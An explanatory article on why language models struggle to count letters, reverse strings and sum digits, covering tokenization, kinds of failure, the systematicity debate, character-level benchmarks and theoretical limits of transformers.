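# Letter counting and digit reversal as tests of symbolic reasoning in language models, and what failures on them show

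## What are these tasks, and what does a language model receive when it is given one?

"How many r's are in strawberry?" is the best-known test of letter counting in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The answer is three, but in the summer of 2024 ChatGPT usually gave two. Other chatbots made the same mistake, and screenshots of it spread on social media. Language Log's *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* (2024), a post on a linguistics blog, collected several at the end of August. In one exchange, first published by Kit Eaton in the magazine Inc, the user spelled the word out and counted three. ChatGPT called this a clever way of splitting up the word but still answered two. The novelist John Scalzi described persuading a chatbot to give the right number, then asking again in the same conversation and getting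 the wrong one.

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was then developing a project code-named Strawberry, and the coincidence added to the joke. Willison (2024) quotes Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, as saying that the team had picked a random word. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that by November 2025 the most advanced models answered the question correctly when users asked it directly, though slight variations could still produce errors.

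### Four exact functions

Letter counting is a function in the mathematical sense, a rule that assigns exactly one output to each input. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2026), a large set of test questions about the characters in words, translates the strawberry question into the expression count('r', 'strawberry'), which a line of code can evaluate. The word's meaning doesn't affect the result. Three other functions of this sort matter here. In the table, s₁s₂…sₙ stands for the characters of a string in order, and d₁d₂…dₙ for the digits of a number.

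| Function | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Letter counting | the number of positions i at which sᵢ is the given letter | r in "strawberry" → 3 |
| String reversal | sₙ…s₂s₁ | "strawberry" → "yrrebwarts" |
| Digit reversal | dₙ…d₂d₁ | 4827193 → 3917284 |
| Digit sum | d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ | 4827193 → 34 |

Each task has one right answer once a few conventions are set, such as whether a capital R counts as an r and whether 120 reversed is 021 or 21. A computer can then check the answer.

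### From characters to tokens

A person reading the question sees the ten letters of "strawberry", but the network inside a language model receives only numbers. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens, which are usually chunks of several characters. It then replaces each token with its token ID, which is its number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. English text averages about four characters per token, according to OpenAI's help page. Vocabularies typically hold between 50,000 and 200,000 tokens, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), an introduction for researchers outside the field.

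Tokens are a compromise between whole words and single characters. A vocabulary of whole words would always be incomplete, because people keep coining new ones. Single characters would cover everything, but they would make each text about four times as long, so the network would need more computing power to process it.

Most tokenizers split text into tokens using byte-pair encoding. OpenAI introduced the method to large language models with GPT-2, which had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (*Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer*, 2025). *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure, which starts with a large body of text split into bytes. In plain English, each byte is one character. The procedure merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens into a new token, adds that token to the vocabulary, and repeats. To tokenize a new text, the tokenizer splits it into bytes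 and applies the merges in the order it learned them.

For example, suppose the training text consists of six words: strong, street, strip, straw, stop and law. The most frequent pair is s+t, which occurs five times, so "st" becomes a token. The most frequent pair is then st+r, with four occurrences, so "str" becomes a token. The next is a+w, with two, so "aw" becomes a token. If learning stops there, the tokenizer splits "straw" into str | aw. The split depends on how often pairs occur, not on meaning or syllables, so a training text with many more occurrences of "raw" and fewer of "str" could have produced st | raw instead.

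GPT-4's tokenizer splits the real word "strawberry" in much the same way. Liang's *Why ChatGPT Can't Count How Many Rs in Strawberry* (2024) shows the pieces as str | aw | berry, with the IDs 496, 675 and 15717. Spicker's blog post originally gave the split as straw | berry, but Spicker corrected it to the same three pieces after a comparison with the tokenizer itself. Published accounts often get this split wrong. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) gives the pieces as "str", "raw" and "berry", which cannot be right because together they spell "strrawberry", with four r's. *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025) gives "st", "raw" and "berry", which do spell the word, and a tokenizer with a different list of merges could produce them.

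All these splits are for the word standing alone. In the middle of a sentence, a space comes before the word, and tokenizers commonly attach that space to it. Vocabularies therefore often contain the same word twice, with and without a leading space, under unrelated IDs, as *Say Anything but This* (2026) describes. Capital letters can also change the token. The LessWrong post *LLMs can't see pixels or characters* lists the eight numbers that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, receives for "How many R's are in strawberry?": 5299, 1991, 460, 885, 553, 306, 101830 and 30. The seventh represents the whole word "strawberry" and the space before it.

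The number 101830 is an arbitrary position in the vocabulary, so nothing in it corresponds to an r, and another model's tokenizer will use a different number. The network first replaces each ID with an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that training has adjusted so that tokens with similar uses get similar lists. Training can also put information about spelling into an embedding. The input itself only identifies the token, so whatever the network computes about its letters has to come from what it learned in training.

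### How tokenizers cut numbers

Designers have mostly stopped letting frequency determine how numbers are split into tokens. GPT-3, from 2020, still did this, with erratic results. In the LessWrong post's example, 2020 is a single token, but 2021 is split into 20 and 21. Later tokenizers follow fixed rules, which vary by model. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that Google's PaLM, the early versions of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models give every digit its own token, while newer Llama versions and OpenAI's open-weight models have a token for every number of one, two or three digits. For example, the token lists in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) show that the number 10 is one token in Llama 3 and two in Qwen2.5.

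Companies do not always say which rule their models use to split numbers into tokens. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) inferred that Anthropic's Claude models group digits in threes, based on the token counts that Anthropic's service returned in September 2026.

When a tokenizer groups digits in threes, the direction of grouping also matters. Llama 3.1 groups from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100 | 000 | 0, as Zheng and colleagues note. By the same rule, 4827193 becomes 482 | 719 | 3, whereas people write it as 4,827,193. When asked for the digit sum of this number, Qwen receives it as seven tokens, one for each digit it has to add, while Llama 3.1 receives three and must first work out the digits in each, such as 4, 8 and 2 from "482".

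### What "the model" can mean

In each run, called a forward pass, the network passes the embeddings of the tokens so far through a fixed stack of layers and outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A program then picks a token using those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer sequence. The model generates every reply this way, one token at a time.

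The most stripped-down form of the test requires the reply to be a bare number. This is demanding because the model must produce the "3" in its next forward pass, so all the counting has to happen inside its layers, with no written working.

The network can also write out intermediate steps before its answer, which is called chain of thought. The user can ask for this ("spell the word first, then count"). The steps give the network more forward passes, and they can also give it the individual letters that the tokenizer had merged. When a reply starts by spelling s, t, r, a, w and so on, each letter generally becomes its own token, and every later forward pass receives those tokens as input.

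Reasoning models do this by default and at length, often in tokens that the user never sees. In an example from *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, answers a letter-counting question by writing out the string one character at a time and putting a running number beside each match. In a trace from *Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025), a model counts the r's in the misspelled word "strawberrry". It lists the letters and correctly places r's at positions 3, 8, 9 and 10, then goes back and forth on whether the user meant "strawberry", for which it gives a count of two. The amount of writing depends on the reasoning setting. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 produced an average of 21 tokens for an addition problem at the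 minimum setting and 3,779 at the maximum.

Many chatbots have access to tools. The network writes a short program such as "strawberry".count("r"), ordinary software runs it, and the result comes back as further input. That software works on characters, so tokens no longer interfere with the count. The network still has to recognise that the question calls for code, write the code correctly, and copy the word accurately. Uzan and Pinter mention spelling instructions and code as ways around the difficulty.

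"The model got it wrong" can describe any of four systems: a network that has to answer at once, the same network asked to write out its steps, a reasoning mode, or a network with a code interpreter. A product name alone does not identify which one answered. In September 2026, for example, ChatGPT's voice mode miscounted the e's in "seventeen". An OpenAI employee replied that it was running an older model and had not passed the question to a stronger one (Landymore, 2026, *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*).

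### Three kinds of failure

An error on one of these tasks can arise at different points between the question and the answer.

A **representation failure** is an error that occurs because the input does not give the model usable access to the symbols the rule acts on. Liang compares this to asking someone who knows no Chinese how many strokes are in the character for "love". The person may count perfectly well but doesn't know which strokes make up the character.

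Missing letters in the input do not by themselves make the task impossible. A commenter on *LLMs can't see pixels or characters* pointed out that a person who hears the strawberry question has no letters in view either, and answers by recalling the spelling and counting. The author replied that models do memorise the spelling of many tokens, but that they then depend on memory for something that would be trivial if they received characters, and that a model that can recall a word's letters may not be able to do so while counting. Whether a given error is a representation failure therefore depends on both the tokenizer and what the model learned about the token in training.

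In a **readout failure**, the correct information can be found inside the model but does not determine its answer. Parents do something similar when they call one child by another's name, even though they know which child is in front of them. A language model would have a readout failure if its internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output, encoded a count of three while its most probable next token was "two".

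A **reasoning failure** is an error in choosing or carrying out the steps of a task even though the symbols are available. Someone counting coins they can see clearly may still count one twice, or lose track and start again from the wrong number. Language Log's *The cosmic jam from whence it came* quotes a ChatGPT reply with this kind of error, which a user had posted online, but cautions that such posts may be fake. The reply writes "strawberry" one letter per line and places the r's at positions 3, 8 and 9, but gives the total as two.

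That reply includes the working, so anyone can find the step that went wrong. If the reply is only "two", the error could have arisen in several ways. The network may have no usable record of the spelling and produce a plausible small number. It may encode all three r's but give an answer that follows a familiar association, such as the double r that people ask about when they are unsure how to spell "berry". Or it may retrieve the letters and miscount them. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to change what the model receives or examine what happens inside it.

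## Why would such simple functions test symbolic reasoning?

Symbolic reasoning means applying an explicit rule to symbols based on their identity and position, regardless of their meaning or familiarity. Most reasoning tests also involve other abilities. A model that answers a legal question correctly may have followed a rule, retrieved a similar case or picked up a hint from the wording, and we can seldom tell which from the answer alone. Letter counting and digit reversal largely isolate symbolic reasoning because the rule fits in one sentence and the question requires no knowledge of the world. A computer can also check the answer.

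Researchers can also easily generate questions that almost certainly weren't in the model's training data, because there are about 141 trillion ten-letter strings. Longer strings make the task harder without changing the rule. *SortBench* (2025) makes a similar case for sorting lists, which people do reliably, if tediously, and which takes only a simple algorithm. In one variant, the model has to ignore what number words mean and put them in alphabetical order, so that "one, two, three" becomes "one, three, two".

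### What the results of a rule-follower would look like

A system that executes the rule should do equally well whichever letters it receives. This follows from the functions themselves. Let π be any one-to-one renaming of the letters, c the letter to count and s the string. Then:

count(π(c), π(s)) = count(c, s)

reverse(π(s)) = π(reverse(s))

If π exchanges r and k, for example, "strawberry" becomes "stkawbekky", which has as many k's as "strawberry" has r's. Counting is equally easy in both, whereas memorized facts about "strawberry" help only with the real word. A system that counts the letters should therefore be as accurate on random strings as on familiar words. A digit sum does depend on which symbols appear, because a 7 contributes more than a 1, but not on their order: 4827193 and 9318274 both give 34.

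A system that counts letters should be about as accurate when the answer is rare as when it is common, if the strings are the same length. A given letter seldom occurs more than twice in an English word, so a model can score well on a careless test by guessing small numbers. If the answer to 70% of the questions is one, a system that always outputs "one" scores 70% but gets all the rest wrong.

Errors on longer inputs need careful interpretation, because a system that follows the right rule can still make mistakes. If each step goes wrong with probability ε, the chance of completing n steps correctly is (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 1%, accuracy is about 90% for ten letters, 82% for twenty and 67% for forty. This decline is gradual, so a sudden drop at the longest length seen in training would suggest that the system had learned something narrower than the rule.

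*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) points out that humans are also imperfect at rule-like generalization. A small gap in performance between familiar and random strings therefore does little to distinguish a model from a person.

### The debate on systematicity

These predictions also appear in older arguments about the human mind. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised connectionism, the theory that the mind works like a neural network. They observed that nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John", and called this property systematicity. A traveller who memorises a phrase book could know one sentence but not the other, because each phrase is a separate item. Fodor and Pylyshyn explained systematicity by proposing that thoughts, like sentences, consist of reusable parts.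 They accepted that a network could implement a symbol system, but denied that a network without such parts could explain why people who have one such ability also have related ones.

Symbols may not guarantee systematicity either. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts Aizawa's example of a machine that computes over words such as "John", "Mary" and "loves", and can represent John loving Mary but not Mary loving John. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) grant that someone could build a symbol system with such gaps, but reply that it would need extra restrictions, whereas a symbol system can represent both situations by default.

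Lake and Baroni (2017) studied this issue experimentally in *Generalization without Systematicity*. Their dataset, SCAN, contains 20,910 commands such as "jump twice", which a network has to translate into actions (JUMP JUMP). They trained recurrent networks, an older design that processes text one word at a time. With a random split into training and test sets, the best network got 99.8% of the test commands right. But when the training commands needed at most 22 actions and the test commands needed 24 to 48, the best score was 20.8%.

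In another test, the training set included "jump" only by itself, but other verbs in many combinations. The best network got 1.2% of the combinations with "jump" right. Adding 32 such combinations to the training set raised accuracy on the rest to 88.4%. The networks generalised, but without the "all-or-nothing" pattern that Lake and Baroni expected of a system that had learned the rule.

However, a SCAN score is imperfect evidence of rule-learning. In *Jump to better conclusions*, Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) found that networks that did well on SCAN did not necessarily do well at the reverse task of translating actions back into commands. Newer networks also score much higher. *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice* (2024) reports that Lake and Baroni later reached high accuracy on SCAN by training a transformer, the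 design behind today's language models, on many small tasks in which word meanings kept changing.

Goodale and Mascarenhas examined a network from that later work, which had learned to translate nonsense words into rows of coloured discs. They tested it on 100 strings, varying which word stood for which colour, and it failed this test of renaming. It got 51 strings right under every assignment and 25 under none, so its success on the other 24 depended on the assignment. On one type of string, its accuracy was 62% when the colour held back from the example combinations was green, but 16% when it was yellow. The network also failed the test of length, because it could learn a rule that repeated a disc between two and eight times, as in its training, but not once or nine times.

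Goodale and Mascarenhas add that even a perfect score would not have answered Fodor and Pylyshyn's question of why a mind is systematic. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) likewise distinguishes systematic behaviour from systematic representations. Accuracy on letter counting is evidence about behaviour, and conclusions about what produces it need further evidence.

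### How the tasks entered the testing of language models

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, uses five character tasks to test whether the model could learn "novel symbolic manipulations" from a few examples. In the reversal task, GPT-3 received a word spelled backwards, such as "stcejbo", and had to produce the original, "objects". The test used the 10,000 most frequent words of five to fourteen letters. GPT-3 got 0.09% right with no worked examples in the prompt, 0.48% with one and 0.44% with a hundred.

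GPT-3 did better at solving anagrams than at reversing strings, though anagrams are harder to program. Reversing a string takes one pass through it, while solving an anagram requires a search for a word that fits. With a hundred examples, GPT-3 solved 15.1% of anagrams in which only the first and last letters were in place. The researchers noted that GPT-3 received tokens averaging about 0.7 of a word, so it had to work out which letters the tokens contained as well as manipulate them. Its best result, 67.2%, was on removing punctuation and spaces inserted between the letters of a word. Those marks tend to separate the letters into different tokens, which may have helped, but the task also leaves the letters in their original order.

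GPT-3's arithmetic results give a rough check of the prediction about length. Its accuracy on addition was 100% for two-digit numbers, 80.2% for three-digit numbers, about 25% for four and about 10% for five. If the error rate per digit were constant, 80.2% at three digits would imply about 75% at four and 69% at five, so accuracy fell far more steeply than a constant rate predicts. Memorised answers do not explain the successes, since the researchers found only 17 of their 2,000 three-digit addition problems in the training data. GPT-3's tokenizer split longer numbers inconsistently, which may explain some of the failures.

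In 2022 similar tasks appeared in BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models. They included unscrambling letters, counting objects and working out functions on lists of numbers. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) describes BIG-Bench Hard, a subset other researchers made from 23 tasks on which no reported model had beaten the average human rater. One of the 23 is object counting. *Effectiveness of Chain-of-Thought in Distilling Reasoning Capability from Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of counting the fruits among three pianos, two strawberries, one table and two watermelons. The answer is four, but finding it requires knowing which objects are fruits, so the task is a less pure test of symbol manipulation than letter counting. By 2025 the best models had nearly perfect scores on many of the 23 tasks.

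Two other additions from 2022 were closer to spelling tests. One was joining the last letters of several words, a task that *Tree of Problems* (2024) reuses. The other was LMentry, a benchmark of tasks that are trivial for people, such as giving the first letter of a word or writing a word that contains a given letter. *CUTE* (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2024) objects that a model can pass these tasks without knowing a word's full spelling. Alliteration and acronyms give models plenty of practice with first letters, and a model asked for a word containing b can produce one that starts with b.

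### The same operation on words and on letters

CUTE consists mostly of tasks that depend on every character. Most usefully, it pairs character tasks with word tasks. For example, one task is to add "b" after every "e" in "there", which gives "thebreb", and its counterpart is to add "is" after every "the" in "the sky is blue", which gives "the is sky is blue". Both use the same operation, so a model that succeeds only with words has evidently understood the instruction.

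Edman and colleagues tested openly available models with 7 to 132 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The tests used common English words and short sentences, and each prompt included four worked examples. The models spelled words out very well. They were much worse at telling whether a word contained a given letter, though they could usually tell whether a sentence contained a given word. In the editing tasks, the widest gap between letter and word versions was 72.8 percentage points, when Command-R+, one of the larger models, was tested on insertion.

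The researchers also replaced the words with random strings of consonants. A system that relied on familiarity should have done worse on these strings, while one that followed rules should have done equally well. The models did as well or better on all but one of the character tasks. This is probably because tokenizers have few long tokens for strings such as "fxqg", so the random strings averaged 1.6 characters per token, compared with 5.4 for the words. The exception was joining spaced-out letters into a string, where models sometimes produced a real word instead, such as "conquer" from "c q n r w".

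That error suggests a second cause besides tokens, a bias towards real words. *EXECUTE* (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2025) extended the tests to eight languages and found that models did best in Amharic, the language for which they had the least training data. It then tested Llama 3.3 on English altered in two ways. One forced the tokenizer to split the text into bytes, so that every letter was its own token. The other used a cipher that replaced each letter with an Amharic character. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

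| Operation | On words, ordinary English | On letters, ordinary English | On letters, split into bytes | On letters, in cipher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | 99.9 | 75.7 | 82.8 | 98.6 |
| Inserting | 96.6 | 13.5 | 20.9 | 98.6 |
| Deleting | 96.5 | 67.5 | 78.8 | 98.9 |
| Substituting | 98.5 | 51.4 | 61.5 | 95.5 |
| Swapping | 90.9 | 12.7 | 29.0 | 98.3 |

Llama 3.3 could carry out the letter-swapping procedure, since it scored 98.3% on text in cipher, but it scored only 12.7% on ordinary English. The cause of the difference is less certain. Edman and colleagues attribute much of it to the bias towards real words, which doesn't apply when the text is unrecognisable. But English split into bytes is also rare in training data, and it led the model to produce stray capitals, extra spaces and endless repetition. Some of the low scores in the English column may therefore come from the unusual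 format.

### From "fails the task" to "cannot reason symbolically"

The simplest argument from these failures is that a system that can reason symbolically will count letters correctly, so a model that counts them incorrectly cannot reason symbolically.

The logic is valid, but the first premise is false, because a representation failure can produce a wrong answer no matter how well the system reasons. The premise is plausible only with added conditions: the system will count correctly if it has access to the letters, understands the question and meets no other obstacle. A wrong answer then shows that either the system lacks the ability or one of the conditions wasn't met. To conclude that the ability is missing, a researcher has to establish four things.

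1. The symbols are accessible. Spelling a word on request is weak evidence of this, because CUTE's models could do it and still fail to detect a letter in a word.

2. The system understands the instruction. Word-level versions of a task test this directly, and worked examples help. A hundred examples raised GPT-3's accuracy at restoring words with rotated letters from 3.66% to 37.9%, so part of its initial trouble was probably in recognising the task. The same number of examples barely changed its score on reversal, which points to a different problem.

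3. Nothing else in the task causes the error. The pull towards real words is one such cause, and strict marking is another. CUTE counted "H-E-L-L-O" as wrong where the examples called for "h e l l o". Cognitive scientists draw a related distinction between competence, what a system is able to do, and performance, what it does under particular conditions. Goodale and Mascarenhas give the example of someone who stumbles over a sentence about Bill because of a bad experience with a person of that name. The stumble is no evidence of a gap in the person's grammar.

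4. The tested system is the one the conclusion is about. CUTE's prompts stopped at the opening quotation mark of the answer, which left the models no room to write out their steps first. The results describe models of 2024 answering at once, and do not carry over to a reasoning mode or a model that can run code.

Researchers sometimes conflate these conditions. In *STOCHASTOK*, Sims, Foster and colleagues (2025) describe strawberry-type errors as evidence of "a fundamental inability of LLMs to understand how humans perceive language", but they also name tokenization as a key factor. If tokenization is responsible, the errors come from how the model receives text, and splitting the text differently might fix them. Their experiments support this explanation, since small networks learned similar letter tasks almost perfectly after Sims and colleagues randomly split some of the tokens in the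 networks' training text.

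## What has to be computed to count letters, reverse a string or sum digits?

Someone with a pencil can do all three tasks by going through the symbols one at a time. A language model first has to work out which symbols each token contains. If it must answer without writing out intermediate steps, it also has to fit the whole procedure into a fixed number of layers.

### Counting letters and summing digits

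The obvious way to count the r's in "strawberry" is to recover the spelling from the tokens, compare each letter with r, and add up the matches. GPT-4's tokenizer splits the word into str | aw | berry. Writing 1 for each r and 0 for any other letter gives 001 | 00 | 00110, which sums to 3.

A model could also skip the spelling, because the count for a string is the sum of the counts for its pieces:

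count(c, xy) = count(c, x) + count(c, y)

If a model has learned that the token "str" contains one r, "aw" none and "berry" two, it can count the r's in "strawberry" by adding 1, 0 and 2. The order of the letters doesn't matter. But with 100,000 tokens and 26 letters, there are 2.6 million such counts, and they rarely appear in ordinary text. A model may be able to spell a token without having stored its letter counts.

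Digit sums split up in the same way. The number 4827193, cut in threes from the left, becomes 482 | 719 | 3. The digits of these tokens add up to 14, 17 and 3, for a total of 34. The model has much less to memorise here, since there are only 1,110 tokens of one, two or three digits. It still has to add the partial sums, carrying where necessary, and write the result.

A digit sum is also a weighted count of the digits, equal to the number of 1s, plus twice the number of 2s, and so on up to nine times the number of 9s. Results on whether a network can count are therefore also relevant to digit sums.

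### Reversing a string

For a string of n symbols, the symbol at position i of the output is the one at position n − i + 1 of the input. In 4827193, n is 7, so the output starts with the digit at position 7, then takes the digit at position 6, and so on to give 3917284. Reversal changes the order of the pieces as well as the order inside each piece:

reverse(xy) = reverse(y) reverse(x)

Tokenization complicates the reversal. The tokenizer that splits the input into 482 | 719 | 3 would split the correct answer into 391 | 728 | 4, which shares no token with the input. The model must also combine digits from different input tokens. To write "391", it needs the 3 from the last token and two digits from "719". It could instead write 3 | 917 | 284, which spells the same number, but this tokenizer never splits a number that way, so the model would have seen few such sequences in training.

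Sahasrabudhe (2025), in *Reversal Invariance*, defines reversing a string and reversing its sequence of tokens as separate operations. A model that reversed the tokens of 4827193 and left their insides alone would answer 3719482. The seven digits can stand in 5,040 different orders, so a model would rarely produce that particular error by chance. The predicted error depends on the tokenizer:

| How the tokenizer cuts 4827193 | Tokens of the input | Tokens of the correct reversal | Result of reversing only the tokens |
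|---|---|---|---|
| Single digits | 4, 8, 2, 7, 1, 9, 3 | 3, 9, 1, 7, 2, 8, 4 | 3917284 (correct) |
| Threes from the left | 482, 719, 3 | 391, 728, 4 | 3719482 |
| Threes from the right | 4, 827, 193 | 3, 917, 284 | 1938274 |

A model that had access to the digits but lost track of its position would be more likely to give something like 3917824, with two neighbouring digits swapped. A single answer of either kind is weak evidence, but a pattern of errors that changes with the tokenizer would be good evidence of a representation failure.

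### What one forward pass can do

Suppose every letter or digit is its own token, so spelling is no obstacle. Whether a model can then count letters or reverse a string in one forward pass depends on what a transformer's layers can compute.

Each layer has two parts. In the attention part, every position computes a weighted average of information from other positions. A layer can have many of these averaging operations, which are called heads. In the feed-forward part, a small network transforms the information at each position separately. Information therefore moves between positions only through attention.

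*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to these parts. A RASP program for a task gives a number of layers and heads that should be enough for a transformer to do the task. The paper's program for reversal needs two layers with one head each. RASP numbers positions from 0, so the letters of "hey" are at positions 0, 1 and 2.

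1. The first layer finds the length. It averages a signal that is 1 at position 0 and 0 everywhere else. For "hey" the average is 1/3, and inverting it gives 3.
2. The second layer moves the symbols. Position i fetches the symbol at position 3 − i − 1, so position 0 receives the y, position 1 the e and position 2 the h.

Weiss and colleagues then trained transformers of this size on strings of up to 100 symbols, drawn from an alphabet of 100. The best of four runs reached 99.99% accuracy. With only one layer, average accuracy fell to 23.1%, and doubling the number of heads raised it only to 41.2%, presumably because a network has to compute the string's length before it can fetch the right symbol. In the trained two-layer network, the second layer's attention pattern matched the program's, but the first layer seemed to compute the length differently.

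So a very small transformer can learn to reverse strings. But these networks had an easier job than a chatbot. They trained only on reversal, received one token per symbol, and could use the whole string at every position. The test strings were also no longer than the training strings.

### Why counting is awkward for attention

Attention computes averages, which give the proportion of a letter in a string rather than its count. The letter r makes up 30% of both "strawberry", which has three r's, and "strawberrystrawberry", which has six. Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Can Transformers Count to n?* that a transformer layer with no information about position gives the same output for a sequence and for that sequence repeated twice. To get a count, the network also needs something like the string's length, so that it can multiply 0.3 by 10 to get the three r's in "strawberry".

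RASP programs can count a letter by using a marker at the start of the text. A head attends equally to the marker and to every r. With three r's, the marker receives a quarter of the attention. Inverting 1/4 gives 4, and subtracting 1 for the marker leaves 3. Weiss and colleagues trained a network with one layer and one head to report how often each symbol occurred, and it reached 100% accuracy with such a marker.

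The difficulty grows with length. Three r's and four r's make up 0.3 and 0.4 of a ten-letter string, but 0.003 and 0.004 of a thousand-letter string. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved a result of this kind about parity, which is whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. Any system with an exact count of the 1s could determine parity. Hahn showed that changing one symbol changes a transformer's final activations by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the length of the string. Since changing one symbol always changes the parity, the network's predictions on long strings approach chance.

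Hahn also proved a stronger result for hard attention, an idealisation in which each head uses only the position with the highest score. Fixing a small share of the symbols in the right way can make all the heads attend to them, so the output depends on only a limited number of the remaining symbols, however long the string is. Changing a symbol that the output doesn't depend on alters the parity but not the answer.

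Both proofs assume that the network stays the same size while the input grows without limit. Hahn notes that, for any maximum length, someone could build a transformer that makes no mistakes up to that length, and that the results "need not constitute conclusive evidence" about practical systems. "Strawberry" has ten letters, so these proofs cannot explain why a model miscounts its r's.

The RASP program counts correctly at any length, which seems to contradict Hahn. It can do so because RASP lets the feed-forward part compute any function exactly, including 1/x for very small x. Yehudai and colleagues calculated that an ordinary network would need a feed-forward part whose width grows in proportion to the length of the input.

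They also found a method that needs less computation, but it works only when the embeddings have at least as many dimensions as there are different tokens to count. Each token then gets its own dimension. With three symbols, a could be (1, 0, 0), b (0, 1, 0) and c (0, 0, 1), and adding up the embeddings of "abca" gives (2, 1, 1), the count of each letter. When there are more tokens than dimensions, the embeddings have to overlap, and the counts become noisy. When there are at least twice as many tokens as dimensions, the method's error on some inputs grows at least as fast as √n.

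Yehudai and colleagues generalised this into a bound on any transformer of a given size. For some sequence of N + 1 tokens, the counting error is at least

N/2 − A/(m^(1/d) − 1)

where m is the number of different tokens, d the number of embedding dimensions, and A a measure of how strongly the network can amplify small differences between inputs. As m grows and d and A stay fixed, the second term shrinks and the error approaches N/2.

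The bound places little constraint on counting letters within a word. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 4,096 dimensions and A set to just 1, it stays below zero until the sequence is more than 700 tokens long, and A would normally be far larger. Letter counting also involves only 26 letters, and digit tasks only 10 digits, so embeddings with thousands of dimensions have plenty of room for them. Yehudai and colleagues list their theory's reliance on a fixed A as a limitation. Their result is more relevant to counting how often a word appears in a long document than to counting letters in a word.

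### What networks learn to do

These results concern what a network could compute with suitable parameters. Training may not find those parameters, or may find ones that work only for the input lengths in the training data.

*Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2022) ranks 15 tasks by the kind of memory that the simplest machine for each task needs. A machine that checks parity has to remember only whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. To reverse a string, a machine has to remember all of it, and the simplest suitable memory is a stack, in which only the top item is accessible. The machine puts each symbol on the stack as it reads, then takes them off from the top, which returns them in reverse order.

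Delétang and colleagues trained networks on strings of 1 to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. The strings had only two different symbols, so guessing would get 50% of the output symbols right. On reversal, the best transformer scored 62.3% and plain recurrent networks scored 62.0%. A recurrent network with a stack scored 100%, and an analysis of its memory showed that it put the symbols on the stack and took them off again. Even this network failed on longer strings when it was trained only on strings shorter than ten symbols.

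The 62.3% was measured on strings longer than any in training, and the 99.99% of Weiss and colleagues on strings within the training range, so the two results are compatible. Delétang and colleagues suspected that the transformers failed because their position encodings, the signals that mark each token's place, took unfamiliar values in longer strings. Activations for strings of 50 symbols resembled those for 40, but those for 150 were completely different. In a follow-up, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained networks on short strings with position signals sampled from a much longer range (*Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*, 2023). This raised accuracy on unseen lengths by 12.0% on average across the 15 tasks. Part of the failure therefore comes from the position encoding, which designers can change.

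Delétang and colleagues caution that a model which failed in their experiments might still be able to do the task with parameters their training did not find. Their transformers had five layers, and each was trained on one task.

Chang and Bisk (2024) ran a similar test for counting in *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*. Children who have learned the first few numbers eventually grasp that one more item always means the next number word. To see whether networks generalize in the same way, Chang and Bisk trained small transformers on sequences of up to 50 identical items and tested them on sequences of 51 to 100. In one version, each sequence began with a number and the network had to count on from it, so training covered the numbers up to 100 but never more than 50 items in a sequence.

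The results depended heavily on the position encoding. The best four-layer transformer with rotary encoding, which Llama and Qwen models use, got 98.9% of the larger counts right. Without any position encoding, the figure was 46.1%. The success with rotary encoding disappeared when the test sequences were four times as long as the training sequences.

Another version, closer to letter counting, required the network to keep separate counts for ten different symbols in a mixed sequence. No symbol appeared more than ten times, but the test sequences were longer than those in training. Rotary encoding did worst on this version, so an encoding that helps with one kind of counting can evidently hurt with another. It scored 52.5%, while four-layer transformers with each of the four alternatives scored at least 98%.

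A single-layer LSTM, an older recurrent design, generalised perfectly on these tasks. It can update a running total each time it reads an item. A transformer processes the items in parallel, so a calculation that builds on an earlier result has to happen in a later layer. Chang and Bisk conclude that theorists should not follow RASP in treating counting as a basic operation of transformers. They also point out that the impossibility proofs rely on assumptions such as hard attention or infinitely long input, and that it is unclear how these apply to real systems.

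Researchers have more recently tried to predict which tasks transformers can learn from short examples and extend to long ones. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved that this is possible for a family of problems. Much of the later work uses C-RASP, a restricted variant of RASP built around counting. According to *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025), it can express only linear properties of counts, such as whether a string has more r's than k's. In experiments reported in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026), transformers handled much longer inputs reliably when a C-RASP program for the task existed, and their accuracy collapsed when none did. But the theoretical guarantees assume an idealised learning process, as *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers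 (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains.

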